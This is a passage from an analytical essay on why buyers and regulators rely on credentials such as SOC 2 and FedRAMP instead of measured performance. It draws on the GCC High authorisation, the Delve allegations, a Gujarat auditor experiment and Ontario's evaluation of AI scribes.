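The 7.85 comes from the two conventions, the brackets reflect how much scores vary by chance, and 0.02 is the gap between the products. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the formula squares it.

| Accuracy of the two products | Cases per product |
|---|---|
| 95% and 75% | about 50 |
| 95% and 90% | about 430 |
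| 95% and 93% | about 2,200 |
| 95% and 94% | about 8,200 |

A trial with fifty cases can therefore expose a bad product, but it can't rank two good ones.

Somebody qualified also has to grade the outputs. If a clinician takes ten minutes over each note, grading 2,200 notes from each scribe takes more than 730 hours and costs about $110,000 at $150 an hour. Testing both scribes on the same consultations reduces the cost. Both will fail on some recordings, and only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails help to rank them. If the better scribe alone fails on 1% of consultations and the worse one alone fails on 3%, about 780 consultations are enough, and grading costs about $39,000.

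Whether it is worth spending $39,000 to find out which AI scribe is better depends on the size of the buyer. Suppose a group of clinics writes 40,000 notes a year, and each bad note costs $5 of a doctor's time to correct. If the better scribe gets 2% more of the notes right, it would save the group 800 corrections a year, worth $4,000, which is far less than the price of the test. A national health service that writes 40 million notes would save $4 million a year and should run the test. If this is why gatekeepers rely on credentials, we would expect large buyers to test much more often than small ones, and all buyers to test more where mistakes are expensive.

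Rare failures take far more testing to rule out than common ones. By the rule of three (3 divided by the rate), showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. Good products can also fail such a test through bad luck. A system that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

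Test results go out of date, too. Sellers revise their instructions to a model or replace it with a newer one, so last spring's score may not apply to today's product. A hospital that repeated the $39,000 comparison after every quarterly update would spend $156,000 a year. A company's processes usually change more slowly than its software, so an audit of them may stay relevant for longer.

Results from one site may not carry over to another either. For example, one scribe might get 98% of routine consultations and 80% of complex ones right, while another gets 95% and 92%. At a clinic where 90% of consultations are routine, the first scribe would be more accurate overall, by 96.2% to 94.7%. At a specialist hospital where half are complex, the second would be more accurate, by 93.5% to 89%, so well-run tests at the two sites could favor different scribes.

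Buyers could share the cost of testing. Fifty hospitals that split a $110,000 study would pay $2,200 each. But each hospital would rather wait for the others to pay, and the results would be less useful to hospitals with unusual patients. Certificates avoid the first problem because the seller pays for one audit and shows it to every customer.

### Regulating management where results are hard to measure

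Regulators have the same difficulty with measurement. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares prescribing equipment or methods, setting a standard for results, and requiring companies to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them. A standard for results works where the regulator can measure them cheaply, and prescribed methods work where companies are alike and their technology is stable. Where results are costly to measure and companies differ, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for requiring companies to analyse and plan for their own risks. Much of the AI industry meets both conditions.

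Their main example is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive, and contamination can vary so much within a single lot that one sample may mislead. Plants also differ, and conditions inside them change abruptly. In the 1990s regulators therefore adopted a system called HACCP. A company must identify the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where it can control them, set a limit for each, monitor the limits, correct any breach and keep records. The company chooses the limits itself because it knows its production line best.

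After HACCP began, the US Department of Agriculture found reductions in *Salmonella* of roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, and the combined incidence of illness from seven bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these figures only compare before and after, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. The same problem arises with a Massachusetts law that made companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87% in the 1990s, but many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable programme. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese warns that such strategies will not always change companies' performance significantly.

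Companies also complied poorly. Three years after the rules for seafood took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated them. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. SOC 2 auditors are similarly limited when they test a company's controls against the company's own commitments. Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies have little incentive to list hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find, and that private certifiers probably have reason to be somewhat lenient with clients who pay them.

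Their argument therefore supports AI certificates less than it first appears to. It concerns rules that a government enforces. They expect voluntary standards to suffice only where companies would gain from good management anyway, and ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary for most companies that adopt it. The Department of Agriculture also kept testing alongside HACCP, setting limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* and taking samples to enforce them. The process rules covered what those tests would miss, but a buyer who relies on a certificate alone has no test to catch a bad process.

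### Rewarding only what is easy to measure

Even cheap and accurate measurements can do harm if buyers reward nothing else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) examines employers whose workers have several tasks, only some easy to measure. It uses the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics fear will lead teachers to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

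In the model, the burden of work depends only on total effort, so a worker doesn't mind moving an hour from one task to another. If test practice earns a bonus and encouraging curiosity does not, every hour moved to test practice raises the teacher's pay. A teacher on a fixed salary has no such reason to shift hours, and the salary can be the better contract even when scores are objective and teachers respond strongly to bonuses. More generally, employers should reward a task less when the tasks that compete with it for attention are harder to measure.

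AI companies could respond to buyers in the same way. If hospitals chose AI scribes solely by how few details they invented, a company could improve its score by making notes shorter, even though they would leave more out. Buyers therefore have a reason to look beyond a single score, even if no seller games the test.

However, getting certified is also a measurable task, and engineers who are preparing for an audit have less time to work on the product. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument against heavily rewarding benchmark scores therefore applies equally to certificates. A buyer could reduce this distraction by requiring a certificate but giving no extra credit for additional ones. It could also follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, for example by having security staff check the paperwork and clinicians judge the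 notes.

### A credential has to track quality

The main objection to all these arguments is that they justify a credential only if it tracks the quality that buyers care about. High testing costs explain why a small clinic would want a substitute for testing, but they don't make any particular certificate a good substitute. If certified scribes were no more accurate than uncertified ones, a clinic that wanted accuracy would do just as well buying the cheapest product, certified or not.

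Defenders can reply that careful companies tend to be careful about everything. It is also plausible that companies under pressure take time from testing their product to prepare for the audit. Finding out which effect is larger requires measuring and comparing the performance of certified and uncertified products, so the case for using credentials instead of measurement itself depends on measurement.

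Such a study would not be especially expensive. If researchers ran twenty certified and twenty uncertified scribes on 100 consultations each, they would have to grade 4,000 notes, slightly fewer than the 4,400 that one hospital needs to tell two good products apart without the paired design. If accuracy within each group typically varied by about five percentage points, the study would have a good chance of detecting a five-point gap between the groups. The whole market could then use the result until the certificate or the products changed substantially. A small clinic can reasonably say that testing costs too much, but certifiers, regulators and national health services have a much weaker excuse for not knowing whether products with the certificates they issue or demand are better.

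## The view that sellers shape the credentials buyers rely on

The third explanation for gatekeepers' reliance on credentials is that sellers influence both the credentials and the approval decisions. When a hospital reads a software company's SOC 2 report, the report comes from an accounting firm that the software company chose and paid. A credential can separate careful sellers from careless ones only if careless sellers find it harder to get, and they may avoid that difficulty by shopping around for a lenient examiner. Once many organisations depend on a product, refusing it causes so much disruption that a gatekeeper may approve it despite serious doubts.

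Businesses that help sellers get certified also gain as requirements spread. Complex Systems' *Delve into compliance theatre*, a podcast episode by the software writer Patrick McKenzie, describes some compliance regimes as "intentionally viral". A bank responsible for its suppliers' security asks them for a report, and they ask their own suppliers for one. Each request brings customers to auditors and audit software companies, whether or not it makes anyone's data safer.

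### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

An auditor can have a reason for leniency without taking a bribe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client brings in a profit of $5,000 a year and stays for six years if it is satisfied. Failing the client then costs the auditor $30,000. Passing it wrongly costs nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case the auditor loses its licence and $1 million in future profit. Leniency pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 3%, because 3% of $1 million is $30,000. In general, it pays when

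profit from keeping the client > chance of discovery × cost of discovery.

A reputation for easy audits attracts more clients, which makes the left side larger. If nobody checks auditors' work, the right side is close to zero.

Auditors can also profit from a reputation for strictness. If buyers trusted strict auditors more, sellers with good security would pay extra to hire one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions some evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices in an Indian market for pollution audits. But this works only if buyers notice who signed the report, and a questionnaire that asks whether a seller has a SOC 2 report may not record the auditor's name.

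Credit ratings offer some evidence of the conflict. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared a rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### How GCC High got its authorisation

In 2011 the Obama administration told US agencies to use cloud services wherever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. It set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that one security review could serve every agency. A cloud company hires and pays an outside firm to assess its product, and FedRAMP's staff review the result.

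The non-profit newsroom ProPublica has reconstructed how Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) went through this process. It used internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. GCC High is a suite of Office 365 services for information whose leak could do severe or catastrophic damage.

FedRAMP's small staff could not keep up with applications, so many agencies reviewed products themselves against its standards. The Justice Department did this with GCC High after Microsoft's assessor had evaluated it. Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the product in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. Her approval also put GCC High on FedRAMP's online marketplace as "in process", which amounted to free advertising. Other agencies could adopt the product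 while FedRAMP conducted its own review, which began that April.

FedRAMP requires companies to encrypt data as it travels between servers. Its reviewers asked Microsoft for data-flow diagrams showing the path data takes and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft said that drawing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where encryption happened. The reviewers supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail they wanted. Members of the review team said Amazon and Google routinely provided that detail.

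Microsoft's assessors had doubts too. A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 Coalfire and Kratos, which assessed GCC High one after the other, both privately admitted that it was difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put to a paying client, and its reviewers learned of the doubts this way. A truly independent assessor would not need a confidential channel. FedRAMP later placed Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder.

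In the summer of 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers stole senior officials' emails through GCC, the cheaper version of the cloud, which FedRAMP had authorised. After a call from the White House, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, concluded that he should hold all companies to the same standard, and that FedRAMP would be blamed politically if hackers broke into any service it had authorised. That October he ended the review and told Microsoft that it would have to start again. Over three and a half years, his staff had spent 480 hours on the review, about twelve weeks of work for one full-time reviewer, and held 18 technical sessions, but they still did not have the diagrams.

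Microsoft then sought help from its customer. In December 2023 Rogers, by now the department's chief information officer, joined Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, at a meeting with FedRAMP and criticised the programme's work. Pentagon officials also called FedRAMP about the stalemate. The Pentagon requires its contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards, and contractors that had bought GCC High feared for their contracts.

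In 2024 a new director restarted the review with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and tried to examine other evidence. The team managed to review only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But it noted that refusing authorisation would affect agencies already using the product, and judged authorisation with continued oversight the "better value". FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with a cover report that described its deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

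The companies dispute parts of this account. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout, never received the 2024 team's criticism and has met the conditions of the authorisation. Bergin told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings it wanted, and that evaluating cloud products was the assessors' job. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and does not regard its discussions with FedRAMP as a back channel. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High, but said the payment system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations.

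The GSA also described FedRAMP's role more narrowly than a 2024 White House memorandum did, which called for an expert programme that could validate companies' security claims. The GSA told ProPublica that the role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have the information to decide for themselves. The authorisation is easier to defend on that reading, since the cover report described the gaps to agencies. But agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, and the programme was supposed to spare them from repeating one. FedRAMP itself now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million.

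### What widespread use changes

Suppose a product's unknown flaws would cost an agency $10 million on average, and choosing a rival before deployment would cost it $2 million. A reviewer who weighs only these costs should refuse the product. But once the agency has moved its email and files to the product, leaving might cost $30 million, and the same reviewer should approve it even though the evidence about the product has not improved.

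In this example, the number of agencies using the product makes no difference, because the risk from a breach and the cost of moving both rise in proportion to it. In practice the number probably matters, because each agency has officials who will complain about a refusal. They can be sure of the cost of moving, whereas a breach may never happen.

Microsoft may not have planned any of this. The company blames the delays partly on the lack of a standard for diagrams, and two people involved in building such services told ProPublica that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which rely on decades-old code. But each year of delay made approval harder to refuse, so an incomplete answer was less risky for Microsoft than for a newcomer with no government customers.

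FedRAMP could remove the effect by banning use during a review, but a ban would have kept GCC High out of government for nearly five years, and the Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres. It might be better to let a few agencies use a product under a provisional approval that expires on a fixed date. The agencies would then have to prepare for a refusal, and the product would remain easy to stop using during the review.

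### Pressure from Microsoft or fear of blame

The same events also fit the view that credentials protect the approver. Rogers had won praise for modernising the department's technology, and ProPublica notes that she would have been left to answer for a serious hack if FedRAMP had refused its authorisation. She therefore had her own reason to side with Microsoft. A Justice Department official says that Bergin urged the department to "throw around our weight", which suggests pressure from the seller, but the department may already have been willing to help. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says that there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the decisions about GCC High, and that she stands by the evaluation behind her approval.

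FedRAMP's officials faced blame whatever they did. After the White House call, they could expect trouble if they authorised an insecure product, but if they refused, the agencies would have blamed them for the disruption. Authorising it with a written warning reduced both risks, because the agencies kept their service and FedRAMP could point to the warning after a hack. Fear of blame explains this compromise better than lobbying does, but refusal was so unattractive only because the product had spread through government. The decision could also have been sensible, if the team was right that continued oversight would improve security more than forcing agencies to switch products.

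The GCC High case alone can't separate these explanations, but comparisons with other products would help. If FedRAMP refuses small companies that have similar gaps in their documents, either widespread use or the seller's influence probably made the difference for Microsoft. If agencies also press FedRAMP to approve widely used products whose sellers have not lobbied them, the officials' own exposure is probably enough to explain the pressure. FedRAMP should have much of the information needed, including how long each review took and which agencies were already using the product.

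Nor does the case show that GCC High is less secure than its rivals. The reviewers complained mainly that they could not tell.

### The allegations against Delve

The start-up Delve sold software to companies that wanted SOC 2 reports and other compliance credentials, and advertised AI agents that would get them through the process in days. Investors valued it at $300 million in July 2025, and it claimed more than 1,000 customers by January 2026. Several were AI companies that needed the credentials to sell to large organisations. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*, an article for the business magazine Inc., that an anonymous author accused Delve of fraud in March 2026.

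Deepdelver (2026), who wrote *Delve*, claims to work for one of Delve's clients. In December 2025 a few hundred clients received an email saying that their audit reports were fraudulent and had leaked through a public spreadsheet, and some of them compared notes. Deepdelver alleges that Delve gave clients fabricated records of board meetings and tests, that it wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms in India signed them without proper checks. *Delve removed from Y Combinator*, a forum thread, repeats the accusers' claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained identical text.

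Delve denies the main claims. After the leak, its chief executive assured clients that their audit reports remained valid. In a reply on 20 March, the company said that overlap is normal because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls, and that its templates are starting points which customers must review and finalise. It also said that customers can choose their own auditor or use one from its network of independent, accredited firms. *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, a summary of a later company statement, reports that Delve halted all automation that touched audit work, offered free repeat audits and began to rebuild its network of auditors. The company also alleged that a malicious actor had bought access to its platform to take data.

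Some customers had already left, and others began to leave. The dictation company Wispr Flow ran an internal audit and acknowledged gaps "between policy and implementation". This is some evidence from outside the anonymous article, though many companies would find such gaps if they looked. Hills, writing for the news site Villpress, reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve, which it had backed, to leave because trust had broken down. Hills describes the allegations as still contested, and Sherry notes speculation that the accuser has links to a competitor.

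Two companies that use the same cloud provider and template could honestly describe their controls in identical words, but identical test results would be harder to explain. Deepdelver also says Delve told clients that none of its audits had ever failed. If one careful audit in twenty found a serious problem, the chance that 100 in a row would find none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Delve could reply that its software helps clients fix problems before the auditor arrives, so the pass rate would be a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud.

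Deepdelver's account of the price also raises doubts about the work. Delve's offer reportedly fell from $15,000 to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor, and the lower price included ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which security testers try to break into a system. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. Deepdelver says the client never received the test, although a public page about the client's security listed one. But a start-up with plenty of investors' money may also sell below cost to win customers.

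If the allegations are true, the demand for credentials that took little work came partly from the clients. Deepdelver admits that the client's staff knew Delve's ready-made policies were inaccurate, but the client adopted them because nobody had time to rewrite them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable, so collecting a certificate may not protect an approver.

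Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* had already reported concern among accountants that software companies' marketing was pressuring accounting firms to cut corners to compete with high-volume rivals. The AICPA has since issued guidance for its peer reviewers, who check the quality of accounting firms' work, to look more closely at firms that rely heavily on outside platforms, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

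### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

GCC High and Delve are single cases that people noticed because something seemed wrong. Better evidence about paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to change how auditors got their work and pay.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Among the safeguards, auditors could not audit the same plant for more than three years and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the information was unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory,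 the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
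- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors, so they could compare reported and repeated readings under both systems.

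| Late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checkers found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The pattern under the old system is hard to explain as honest error. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Reports clustered just below the limit, where a false reading would look plausible. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, as a gap remained between 39% and 14%.

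Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. Duflo and colleagues also discuss the idea that auditors cannot psychologically be impartial once they are involved with a client, and this result counts against it.

About six months after the last audits, independent teams measured pollution at the plants again. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to roughly twice the estimate. The estimate also shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11 when the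 researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them, and it penalised the worst readings most severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against readings less than one and a half times the limit.

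### Which part of the reform did the work

The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, so they could measure only the effect of the whole package. They argue that the parts depended on one another. Random assignment removes the incentive to be known as lenient, but underpaid auditors still can't afford to take samples. Without back-checks, better-paid auditors can keep the extra money, or pass some of it to the plant, and invent the readings as before. Back-checks without random assignment leave plants free to hire whoever suits them.

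Higher pay alone probably did little. The new system raised the average fee by about 21,000 rupees, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. Auditors who thought only of immediate profit would have kept the extra money without doing the extra work.

The clearest evidence on the effect of a single part of the new system concerns the bonus for accuracy. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The researchers did not introduce the bonus at random, so this estimate assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors under the new system had already reported more pollution at the start of the first year, before the bonus existed, so other parts of the system must also have had an effect. Weaker evidence suggests that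 back-checks mattered on their own. After back-checkers visited an auditor's client under the old system, the auditor's reports on other plants under that system became more accurate.

The combination is powerful in the earlier example of the lenient auditor. Random assignment removes most of the $30,000 that the auditor could lose by failing a client, because the client can no longer dismiss it. A 20% chance of a back-check that always detects a false report raises the expected cost of lying from almost nothing to $200,000. An auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

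### Whether the reform would work for software

Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors, and they knew of no market where the audited company did not do the hiring. They warn that the details of any reform would have to differ between markets. A financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, for example, so assignments might have to last for several years. The same would apply to a complicated cloud service, but perhaps less to a small software company with a standard set of tools.

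Software audits are also harder to repeat in some ways than chimney measurements. An engineer can repeat a measurement ten days later with the same instruments, whereas two competent auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a company's risk assessment is adequate. But many SOC 2 tests are factual, such as whether laptops have encrypted disks or whether departing employees lost their access on time, and a second auditor could repeat these from preserved records. Fabricated board minutes would be harder to detect on paper, but a few phone calls to the listed attendees might expose them.

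Back-checks would suit high-volume audits well. If a professional body repeated one SOC 2 audit in twenty at full cost, the total bill would rise by about 5%. An auditor who issued one false report would usually escape, but one who issued 200 would almost certainly be caught (the chance of escaping would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000). The body would still need a way to punish the auditors it caught and a source of money, such as a small levy on every report. Sellers might resist paying the levy, and buyers would have to care enough to insist on reports from participating auditors.

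Random assignment of auditors would be harder to introduce for SOC 2, because no regulator backs that credential. A state environmental board can order plants to accept an auditor, but a software company could choose a different credential. Random assignment would be easier where the law already requires outside approval, as with the notified bodies that EU makers of medical devices choose and pay. It could also become relevant to frontier developers if governments require them to undergo audits.

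Even a perfect system of auditors would probably not have changed the outcome for GCC High. FedRAMP's own reviewers did much the same job as the back-checkers in Gujarat, and they heard about the assessors' doubts as early as 2020. They had enough information to refuse the product by October 2023, and for a while they did. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the study in the year before the experiment, so a plant could lose its electricity after a bad report. FedRAMP could not make an equally credible threat once the Justice Department, other agencies and defence contractors depended on the product.

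## What buyers of medical AI weigh when they choose

All three explanations assume that buyers give credentials more weight than measured performance. AI scribes are a good way to check this, because several buyers have published how they chose one. Most of the buyers whose choices are on record ran some kind of test, but in the two best-documented cases the results had little effect on which vendor they chose.

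### Ontario's 530 points

In April 2025, Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, opened a list of approved AI scribe vendors chosen through a competition. Clinics may buy from the list but don't have to. Bidders first attested that their products met mandatory requirements, such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Evaluators then scored those bidders out of 530 points. Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, published the scoring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

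| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security controls, including audit reports and risk assessments | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, such as interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
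| Accuracy of sample notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points, or 70%, to pass, and no criterion had its own minimum. A vendor that scored zero on accuracy, bias controls and security could still pass with as many as 407 points. One that scored zero on its presence in Ontario could collect at most 371, so it would pass only with full marks on everything else.

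Few real bidders would score zero on anything, so the averages are more informative. The average approved vendor could have lost all its accuracy points and still passed by 22. Without its Ontario points, it would have scored 269, or 277 with perfect accuracy, both far below the passing mark.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report was worth 20 of the 530 points, the same as the accuracy of the sample notes. Seven questions about local partnerships, experience in the province, ownership and the location of the headquarters determined the points for presence in Ontario. Those points and the points for accepting the contract made up 212 of the 530, or 40%, though neither criterion has much to do with whether the notes are right.

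A provincial government may have sound reasons to favour local companies, such as jobs or the ease of holding a nearby firm to Ontario's privacy law. An unaltered contract protects the agency and its lawyers, which fits the blame view. The Ontario competition therefore clearly shows a buyer giving measured performance little weight, but only partly shows credentials taking its place.

### What the two recordings revealed

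Supply Ontario measured accuracy by giving every bidder the same two simulated conversations between a clinician and a patient. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, compared the bidders' notes with the recordings. They found at least one kind of inaccuracy in the notes of each of the 20 vendors that later won approval.

Nine of the 20 systems invented content. Some added a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and evaluators also found "no masses found" in a note although the recording contained no discussion of masses. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

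Two recordings are too few to rank the products, since a system that gets one note in ten wrong would still get both right 81% of the time. The errors may also make the systems look worse than they were. If one recording contained a drug name that was hard to make out, many systems could have made a mistake for that same reason, and the twelve errors would be closer to one failure than to twelve independent ones.

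The vendors generated the notes on their own premises and submitted them with a signed statement that they were unedited. A vendor could still have run a recording through its system several times and submitted the best note. The auditor did not find that any vendor had done so, but if some did, their systems' usual notes were worse than the ones they submitted.

The result casts some doubt on the argument that buyers use credentials because testing is expensive. Supply Ontario had already paid for its test, and giving the scores more weight would have cost nothing. Its best defence is that the test was too small to deserve much weight. That is fair, but it could have afforded a larger one. Fifty recordings per system would have been enough to expose a bad product, and grading the resulting notes from all 20 approved systems would have cost about $25,000 at the rates assumed earlier, a small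 sum for a list meant to serve a whole province.

### Missing paperwork and requests for more of it

The competition was also lax about credentials. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 certificate or certificate from HITRUST, a health-sector security scheme. Five submitted neither a threat risk assessment nor a privacy impact assessment. All 20 declared that they kept the necessary documents. When vendors sent a SOC 2 report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but did not check whether it covered risks specific to AI. They also accepted the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada.

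Clinics would not have learned this from *Tender-20123*, Supply Ontario's web page for the arrangement, which states that vendors had to provide at least one recognised security certification. The bidding rules may explain the difference, because they allowed vendors to submit a timeline for producing their documents instead of the documents themselves.

An approved list also becomes a credential, because clinics that use it are trusting someone else's check. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, the family doctors Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, who use scribes themselves, recall the assurance that approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage. They consider the reliance on vendors' unverified claims the audit's most important finding, more important than the invented content that made the headlines. Giancola and Vescera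 report in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked* that ADGScribe, a product on the list, advertised testimonials from doctors who seem not to exist. Checking the testimonials with a few phone calls would probably have raised suspicion.

Some of the auditor's recommendations involve measurement, including more weight for accuracy, minimum scores, evidence of bias testing and live demonstrations. Others involve more documentation, including a yearly SOC 2 Type 2 report or similar from every vendor and a feature that makes clinicians attest that they have reviewed each note. None specifies how many recordings a future accuracy test should use. An auditor can count missing reports more easily than she can judge whether fifty recordings are enough, which fits Power's argument that audits pull organisations towards what auditors can check.

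Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. It considered the combined weight of the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria appropriate. That is reasonable in principle, since a mandatory requirement can matter more than any number of points, but vendors themselves attested that they met the mandatory requirements.

The agency accepted the other recommendations but acted on some sooner than others. Its current scribe contracts already required annual SOC 2 reports. For future competitions, it promised minimum scores to emphasise security and privacy controls, but did not mention accuracy in that part of its reply. It would ask vendors for bias test results and "consider" live demonstrations, which would let it test the products itself.

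### Objections to the audit

The consultant Will Falk, quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), objected to the criticism because the tests dated from 2024 and better systems had appeared since. Henry Li, an emergency doctor, makes the same point in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026). They are probably right about the products on sale today. But the approved list runs until April 2028, with an option for another year, so if old results mean little, Ontario has more reason to test again.

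Ontario's procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, stressed that the errors arose while officials were reviewing the AI scribes, not during appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true of the errors in the audit, but Supply Ontario went on to approve the systems that made them.

The stronger objection is that doctors review scribes' notes before relying on them. Li compares scribes with dictation, which doctors also have to check, and Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compares them with a medical student who writes the first draft. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, told Glauser that a scribe had recorded an Iranian patient as Iraqi and a patient who had two drinks a week as a non-drinker. He said he corrected both errors immediately.

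Giving accuracy a low weight might be defensible if doctors' review caught every error, because accuracy would then affect only the time they spend on corrections. Nobody in this debate gives figures on how many errors survive review. Doctors may well notice the wrong name for a drug they have just prescribed, but omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page is wrong. The audit found many omissions, and doctors in Ontario did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

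A later Canadian programme tested products more actively. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded digital health organisation, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year AI scribe licence (C.D. Howe Institute, *Scaling Up*, 2026). An outside advisory group set the requirements and took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. The programme drew on Ontario's work and shared one evaluation among many provinces, which is one way to spread the cost of testing.

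An independent evaluation of the programme found that about 90% of clinicians considered the tool valuable and roughly three-quarters reported saving time. Unlike a certificate, these results come from real use, but they are clinicians' opinions of their own experience and give little indication of how many notes were wrong.

### McLeod Health's blinded test

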